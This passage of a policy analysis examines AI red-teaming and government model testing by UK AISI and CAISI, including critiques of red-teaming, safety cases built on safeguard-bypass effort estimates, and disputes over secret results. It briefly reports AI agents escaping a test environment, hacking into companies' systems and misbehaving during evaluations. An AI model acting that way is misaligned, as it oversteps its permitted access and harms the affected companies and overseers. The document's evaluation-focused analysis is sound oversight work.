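This problem is hardest for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them, and a test of the original model provides little evidence about modified copies. In October 2026, AISI assessed whether developers could make protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method was effective, but AISI found that fine-tuning might undo it.

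*Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic rounds of red-teaming to see whether updates have created new weaknesses or brought back old ones. It also suggests field testing to find out whether the weaknesses experts discover appear in normal use. CSET proposes releasing a model to a small group first, as software companies do. These measures make sense for products that a developer controls. With an open-weight model, the developer can use later test results to warn the public but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

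### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that red-teaming may be security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what to report. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none of the organisers disclosed the full cost. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had fixed the problems.

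All six exercises found problematic behaviour, yet none led a developer to decide against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest one reason is that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release their employer wants, while outside testers may recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it. Government testers in the United States and Britain mostly lack that power too.

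The release decisions are weaker evidence that red-teaming is security theatre than they first appear, because a developer may reasonably release a model after fixing its faults. The six exercises also involved much less capable models than those of 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its cyber capabilities. That decision shows that a developer can act on evidence of danger, but not how much human red-teaming contributed.

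Feffer and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than their subtitle, *Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, might suggest. In every exercise, red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk. Practitioners also accept that it is immature. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on tests of more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft, acknowledge many open questions about how to conduct it.

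As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers have the same resources as the attacker they are imitating, and who is responsible for fixing what they find. The question about acceptable risk is especially useful because it has to be answered first. If no finding would have changed the decision to release a model, the exercise was only for show as far as that decision was concerned, however skilled the testers were.

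### What AI testers can learn from cybersecurity

Several of the same researchers later argued in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) that many of these problems already have solutions, and that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning an engagement in advance or scanning a system for weaknesses. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, especially in security agencies, but the two fields clearly had little contact.

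Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI testers adopt three practices from cybersecurity. Testers should base their threat models on intelligence about real attackers. They should agree written rules of engagement with the developer, covering the scope of the test, legal protection for the testers and when they may publish. They should also build and maintain shared tools instead of relying on research code that nobody updates.

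The rules should also specify who tells other affected companies about a weakness. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the weakness. Google later released models with the same weakness. A government tester who works with several developers is well placed to prevent this, if its agreements allow it to share what it learns.

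AI weaknesses are often harder to fix than software bugs. A programmer can usually correct a bug with a small change, but researchers have studied some attacks on image-recognition systems for over a decade with little progress in stopping them. Sinha and colleagues recommend addressing whole classes of weakness, as Anthropic did when it restructured its safeguards, and adding other defences around the model.

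Critics reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software, and that forcing them into cybersecurity's structure could hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers do not care about the distinction and will use whichever route is easiest. This answer is convincing for an AI agent connected to a company's network, but less so for testing weapons risks, where the imagined attacker wants information from the model and does not need to break into anything. Rules of engagement and realistic threat models are still useful in those tests.

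### Making the result part of an argument

UK AISI's approach is to stop asking a red-team exercise to prove safety alone. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post from February 2025, says that safeguards will become more important as models become more capable. The accompanying paper, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, sets out five principles that together form a plan:

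| Principle, in brief | Where red-teaming comes in |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards have to achieve | Gives testers an attacker to imitate and a standard to judge by |
| Describe the safeguards and how they work together | Shows testers which parts to attack separately and together |
| Collect evidence on whether they are sufficient | Provides much of this evidence |
| Plan how to keep assessing them after release | Sets a schedule for new tests |
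| Justify whether the evidence and the plan are enough | Requires the developer to explain what the testers could have missed |

The last principle addresses the asymmetry most directly. A developer who reports that testers found nothing must also explain why that is good enough for the risk in question.

Red-team results can support a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular context. Engineers already write safety cases for systems such as nuclear power stations and aircraft. In the simplest kind for AI, the developer argues that a model cannot do serious harm, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. This argument depends on testers having drawn out the model's full ability, so AISI's later findings on computing budgets make it harder to defend. Once a model has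 the dangerous ability, the argument no longer holds and the developer has to rely on safeguards.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) gives an example of a safety case for that situation. In it, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts the estimate into a model of how many people would make that effort and how much harm they could do, and updates the result as conditions change after release.

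As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse a model, and red-teamers need 40 hours to get past its safeguards. If 5% of those 200 people would persist that long, about 10 a year would succeed. If someone then publishes a technique that cuts the effort to one hour, and 60% would persist that long, the number rises to 120, and the developer has to fix the weakness or restrict access. The red team only needs to show how much work it takes to break the safeguards, not that they are unbreakable.

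However, the red team measured only one of these numbers, the forty hours. The 200 people and the 5% come from intelligence and judgement, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. A task that takes a professional forty hours may take a beginner 400, or someone with a new idea only two. Writing the argument down lets a critic see which number is weakest and challenge it. But a precise-looking total can hide how much of it is guesswork, particularly when the developer that wants to release the model also writes the case.

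Kaur suggests a stricter rule, under which the confidence claimed in a safety case could never exceed what its separate pieces of evidence support. But Kaur doubts that this would work neatly in practice, because real safety cases mix statistics with other kinds of argument. A more modest proposal, and an easier one to adopt, is for developers to say when a failure may be too rare for any practical test to find, and to name the other evidence behind their decision.

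## Who can check the results when testing is secret?

To check a red-team result, an outsider needs to know how the testers got it and be able to put similar questions to the same model. How far that is possible depends on the kind of record and the kind of model:

| Record | Who can read it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agency report on an open-weight model | Anyone | A great deal, because anyone can download the model and test it |
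| Agency report on a closed model | Anyone | The methods and the arithmetic, but not the copies without safeguards that testers often use |
| Developer's system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests | Anyone | Only what the company chose to include |
| Classified findings | Officials with clearance and a need to know, and the developer as far as the agency allows | Nothing |

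The British and American agencies differ greatly in how much they publish. AISI's website lists evaluations of named American models, its methods and tools, and the report on its own agents' misconduct in July 2026. CAISI also used to publish evaluations regularly, but it has published much less since June 2026.

### The limits on CAISI

In May 2026, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

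On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises his article, publication was paused while the administration put the executive order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

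The White House did not clearly confirm or deny the story. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

The exact terms of the instruction matter because CAISI did publish again. On 17 July, NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared around the same time and covers another Chinese model, whose developer planned to release the weights by 27 July.

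The simplest explanation is that the pause applied to American models but not Chinese ones. Officials may instead have approved these two reports as exceptions. The centre has also kept working on public guidance and benchmarks, such as DualChem, so the pause seems to apply mainly to results for particular American models.

If so, the centre is publishing the findings that outsiders need least. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and check CAISI's claims about it. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased American model, or with a copy that has no safeguards, so the government's findings about those would be far more useful. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes American models, but as a comparison for the Chinese one.

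The pause has outlasted at least a large part of its reported purpose. The administration finished its testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Some of the pressure to resume publishing has come from Trump's own party. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supports the NSA's role in testing but asks the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek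 helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The July reports offer the second benefit, but publishing only on Chinese models would do little for a business choosing between two American ones.

### What the government disclosed about the August cyber tests

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. It had an obvious reason to reassure people. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But the White House official who confirmed the news gave few details, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

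| Public | Not public |
|---|---|
| The tests are voluntary and measure hacking abilities | The metrics, and the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model" |
| The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Which models, if any, the director has designated |
| The White House reportedly invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the tests | The full list of companies taking part |
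| Officials finished the framework in August | Its text, and how officials will report results |

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, a law that lets anyone request federal records. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

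The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A judge in such a lawsuit can read the withheld records in private and order their release, but would rule on whether the law allows officials to keep them secret, not on whether the tests are sound.

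### Who tests first?

CAISI has published little about American models, so UK AISI became the main government source of published results on them. In September 2026, the White House put that role in doubt.

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It also reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg and that both companies declined to comment.

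Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. Five months earlier, UK AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing.

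The request may not have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of that report, which adds that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) also relies on the Telegraph, so it does not independently confirm the reversal. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the request.

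The reports also differ on what the White House had asked for. Politico reported that UK AISI had to wait until the Americans had finished, while the Telegraph reported that it could not have the models before release at all. The difference matters for safety because a British team that gets a model a week late can still find a fault in time for the developer to fix it before release. If the team gets the model on release day, people are already using it, and the team can probably test only the public version.

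The American case for going first is reasonable in cyber testing. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it, and the government may want to repair its own networks first. These are reasons for a short delay, but they are less convincing for biological or chemical tests, where there is no list of American systems to repair in the meantime.

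A second tester is most useful if it makes its own choices. UK AISI has different specialists and threat information from an American team and answers to a different government, so it is less likely to repeat that team's mistakes. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Readers can compare that finding with CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.2, but they have no such pair of reports for Mythos 5.1.

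The British institute's independence is also limited. It has no legal right to access models, and one informal request from the US government was apparently enough to delay its access. Companies that want good relations with that government will probably comply with the next request.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Much of the secrecy has a good reason. A transcript in which a model gives correct help with a weapon would give the same help to anyone who read it. Experts' notes on which answers are wrong can be nearly as sensitive. Secrecy also lets testers base scenarios on intelligence about what particular groups are trying to do, which they could not reveal without exposing how the government knows. Finally, test questions stay useful for longer when they are kept secret.

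Even a short summary can do harm. If an agency announces that one model is unusually good at a step in making a pathogen, people who want that help will know which model to try. Developers may also be more willing to hand over models without safeguards if they know that embarrassing findings will stay private, although they have little choice once a government makes publication a condition of testing.

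The main problem with secret testing is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes. If two teams disagree about the same model, a reader who sees only their conclusions cannot tell which team to believe. People who can see more than the conclusions often have a stake in them. The developer wants to sell the model, and the administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption as well as "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

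Control over disclosure has also become concentrated. Cairncross reportedly helped stop CAISI from publishing. His office asked for American tests to come first and refused to release the framework documents. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That may well be true, but the move would have those who produce the findings reporting to the officials who decide whether to release them.

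The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Detailed AI test results are riskier to publish than crash data because they could help someone cause the harm being tested for. But car buyers can benefit from a safety rating without seeing the engineers' full measurements, and something similar may be possible for AI models.

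### Publishing methods and summaries

One compromise is to publish a test's methods and overall results but keep the questions and transcripts secret. CAISI (2026) showed that this is practical with a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 that separates the centre's own results from the developer's. The report describes the methods and gives margins of error, so readers can see how certain the comparisons are without learning how to misuse the model.

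The same approach would work for much of a human-led exercise. An agency could describe who the testers were, how long they spent and how they scored the results. It could also name the broad topics and state whether the testers had a copy of the model without safeguards. It might reasonably merge narrow topics into broader ones to avoid revealing what it had not tested.

Readers would still have to trust the specialists' ratings. A second group with clearances could rate the same transcripts, and the agency could publish how far the two groups agreed. The overall agreement rate can mislead when few transcripts are flagged. Suppose each group reads 200 transcripts and flags 10 as dangerous, but only 5 are the same. The groups agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, but they would agree on about 90% if each flagged 10 at random. It would be more informative to report that the second group confirmed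 only half of the first group's flags.

Summaries can also mislead if officials choose which ones to release. An agency that tested ten models and published the four most reassuring results would give a false picture even if every number was correct. A public register of completed tests would make this harder. NIST has announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but a list of models, dates and subjects would let people see which results had not been published. Entries for unreleased models could be added when the models launch.

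Delaying publication can also solve part of the problem. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish once there is a fix. AISI has explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how far this practice suits AI safeguards. It works for faults that a developer can repair, but much less well for dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, because copies of the model will still contain that knowledge however long researchers wait to publish.

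### Outside assessors with security clearances

Some results will remain too sensitive to release even in summary. For these, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes a check inside the classified system. Liu's main objection to Executive Order 14409 is that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside that process has both the expertise and the access to notice an error.

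Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity, and restrictions on outside work mean that they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

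The proposal deals well with the shortage of people who are allowed to check the work. Its assessors would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. An assessor that gets most of its income from a sponsor may hesitate to call the sponsor's test poor. Sending the assessments directly to Congress would help, as would publishing a single line on whether the assessor agreed with the NSA's decision.

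The public would otherwise learn little more than it does now. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so chemical, biological and nuclear testing would need a separate arrangement, perhaps with national laboratories that did not take part in the original test.

Liu's other proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", one of the organisations that get a covered model early. At present, an infrastructure company that is turned down has no published standard to appeal to, and its competitors' customers cannot tell whether officials chose on merit. The list of partners would show thieves where to find the model, which is a reason to keep it secret, but publishing the criteria seems much less likely to help them.
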